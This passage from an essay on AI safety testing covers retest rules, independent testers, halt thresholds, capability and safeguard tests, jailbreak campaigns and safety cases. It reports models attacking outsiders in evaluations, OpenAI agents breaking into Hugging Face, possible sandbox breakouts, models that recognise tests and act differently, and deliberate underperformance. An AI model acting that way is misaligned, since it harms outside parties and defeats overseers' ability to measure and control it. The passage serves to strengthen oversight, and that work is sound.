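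After a correction, the old results no longer describe the model, so the developer can start a new count, but it needs new tasks. If the developer trained the model on the tasks it failed, passing them later may show only that the model has learned those tasks. The developer should still rerun them to check that the correction worked, but only tasks the developer has never seen should count towards the pass. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such tasks under controlled access.

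Some of the new tasks should also be of a different kind. GPT-6 Astra never cheated in a test that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face attack, but it often attacked outsiders in AISI's less familiar scenarios.

A developer could also pass by choosing easier tasks. One safeguard is to run the new tasks on an older model that testers already know behaves badly. Mythos 5, for example, attacked outsiders in 60 per cent of AISI's runs. If it passed the new test, the tasks would be too easy for a retest.

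An independent tester would make this kind of manipulation harder, particularly if a regulator assigned the tester, because a tester that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The tester should choose the tasks, run them and hold the release authority, or at least report directly to whoever holds it. Outsiders would need access to an unreleased model, so the developer would lose some secrecy and some time.

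Everyone should also agree on the criteria for each verdict beforehand. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the researchers froze their safety criterion in advance and gave each hypothesis its own verdict of pass, fail or "not estimable", so they could not respond to a disappointing result by changing which cases counted. By contrast, the pass mark in *AusClinBench* rose from 90 to 95 per cent after the results of an earlier version were known. This made passing harder, and the latest verdict is undecided under either mark, but a developer with a product to sell would be tempted to lower the mark.

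### What has to stop

A single result can justify different halts for different activities. With at most four bad runs in 1,000, the developer may release the model. With five to 16, the test has not shown whether the true rate is above or below 1 per cent, so the developer must hold the release but may keep using the model internally under close monitoring. With 17 or more, the developer must also restrict internal use and pause any training meant to make the model more capable. A model whose true rate was exactly 1 per cent would produce that many bad runs only about 3 per cent of the time. The release threshold uses guarded acceptance to protect the public, while the threshold for restricting internal work uses guarded rejection to protect the developer's research.

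Halting all training would often be a mistake, because the developer may need to train the model further to correct the fault. But if the forbidden act is dangerous during training, such as breaking out of a sandbox, one confirmed case, rather than 17, should be enough to stop that run.

The tests therefore have to cover more than a model's release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it compares typically provide for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to externally deployed models, but to internal use only in some cases, mainly where a model might evade oversight. This limit on internal coverage matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

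Developers will object that their rivals won't stop. This objection is weaker for release, since a well-designed test delays very few clearly safe models. It is stronger for training, where even a short halt can let a competitor catch up. Applying the same test to every developer in a country would help, and some developers now want this. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. A national rule would not bind developers abroad, so a government might reasonably begin by halting releases and halt training only after the worst results.

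### Capability evaluations and safeguard tests

In a capability evaluation, extra attempts make the test stricter. One genuine success shows that the model can do the dangerous thing, even if it fails on later attempts. The developer therefore has an incentive to test with too little effort, not to keep retrying. The rule should set a minimum effort instead of a maximum number of attempts, for example by specifying the tools, the amount of computing power and whether testers must train the model further.

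The rule should also require a positive control, a trial of the same procedure on a model known to have the ability being tested. In Kaur's illustration, a testing procedure succeeds 90 per cent of the time on a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time on an acceptable one. If it fails on a new model, the odds that the new model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Suppose instead that testers use ordinary prompts to look for an act that a dangerous model does once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. They would need about 4,400 prompts without seeing the act to get as much evidence. But if the procedure succeeds 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of model, its failure gives no evidence about which kind the new model is. Kaur notes that developers often build reference models for such controls but rarely publish the success rates. Even a good control would be misleading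 if the model being tested deliberately underperformed.

When testers still can't rule out a capability, the developer should assume the model has it. OpenAI did something similar in December 2025, when it planned as though each new model could reach the "high" level of cyber risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025). This is less disruptive than a halt, because the developer can go on to test the safeguards instead of repeating the evaluation.

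Safeguard tests have to be counted differently because an expert attacker learns from each attempt, so 100 attempts in one campaign are not 100 independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and counts another only when a tester starts from scratch with no shared information. The developer would need 29 campaigns without a success to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in ten succeeds. To show that fewer than one in 100 succeeds, it would again need 299, which would probably exhaust the supply of skilled attackers.

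A low attack success rate may not be good enough, because one attacker can share a working jailbreak with thousands of others. A more useful criterion would be that several expert teams, working for a fixed time, find no attack that works across many harmful requests. After a repair, new teams should do the retest, since the old ones may keep looking near the flaw they found.

### When the test itself is misleading

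More runs do not correct an error that affects every run in the same way. Suppose a model recognises tests and so does something forbidden in only 0.2 per cent of simulated tasks, compared with 5 per cent of real ones. It would pass the 1,000-run test about 95 per cent of the time and the 10,000-run test almost every time.

A test can also mislead because its tasks are unlike real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Prompts from real attackers might be closer to the test sets, but Kaur had no large public collection of those to check. A clean result therefore puts an upper bound on the rate of harm only for prompts like the ones in the test.

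Very rare acts create a similar difficulty. To show that a model does something less than once in 100,000 runs, a tester would need almost 300,000 runs in which it never does so. Kaur points out that a stricter grader, which also flags borderline behaviour, flags more runs and so makes the rate easier to measure. For example, a tester could count every run in which a model searches for passwords it doesn't need, not only those in which it completes an attack. The tester would then have to show that the searches predict attacks.

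For all of these problems, the developer needs evidence from outside the test. It can organise that evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind's framework calls for when a model reaches a dangerous capability level. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. A case for the model in the example might claim that its rate of forbidden acts in tests is below 1 per cent, that it behaves the same way when it believes a task is real, and that monitors would stop it in time if it did not. The 1,000-run test supports only the first claim. To support the other two, the developer could, for example, study the model's internal workings and plant fake attacks to see whether the monitors catch them.

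Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. Most of these cases argue that a finished model is safe because nobody found a serious problem with it before release. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they rely mainly on making safe decisions throughout the design process. A safety case that a company writes at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely justifies what the company already wanted to do. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. That is good practice, but a developer in a hurry may not follow it.

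Numbers in a safety case need a margin of error, just as test results do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example in which a company's risk threshold is 0.25 and the system's estimated risk score is 0.18, so the system counts as acceptable, but the example gives no margin of error. If the score had a standard uncertainty of 0.07, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that the true value was above the threshold.

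A safety case is also a poor substitute for a test with a fixed criterion, because people can persuade themselves with a bad argument. Everyone in the drill shack accepted the bladder effect as an argument that the well was safe. Outside reviewers can catch such mistakes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined a Google DeepMind case that a model was incapable of a certain kind of harm. It judged the case unsound, partly because of unresolved "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. Some of these came from the people who wrote the case. The argument also assumed that people would be overseeing the model, so it did not show that the model itself was incapable of the harm.

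A better rule would require the developer to pass the 1,000-run test and then persuade an outside reviewer that the result would hold in real use. The developer's case would list each assumption with an observation that would disprove it, and any serious unanswered objection would count as a failure. If monitors later saw the model do in real use what it had never done in tests, the approval would lapse and the developer would have to halt again.
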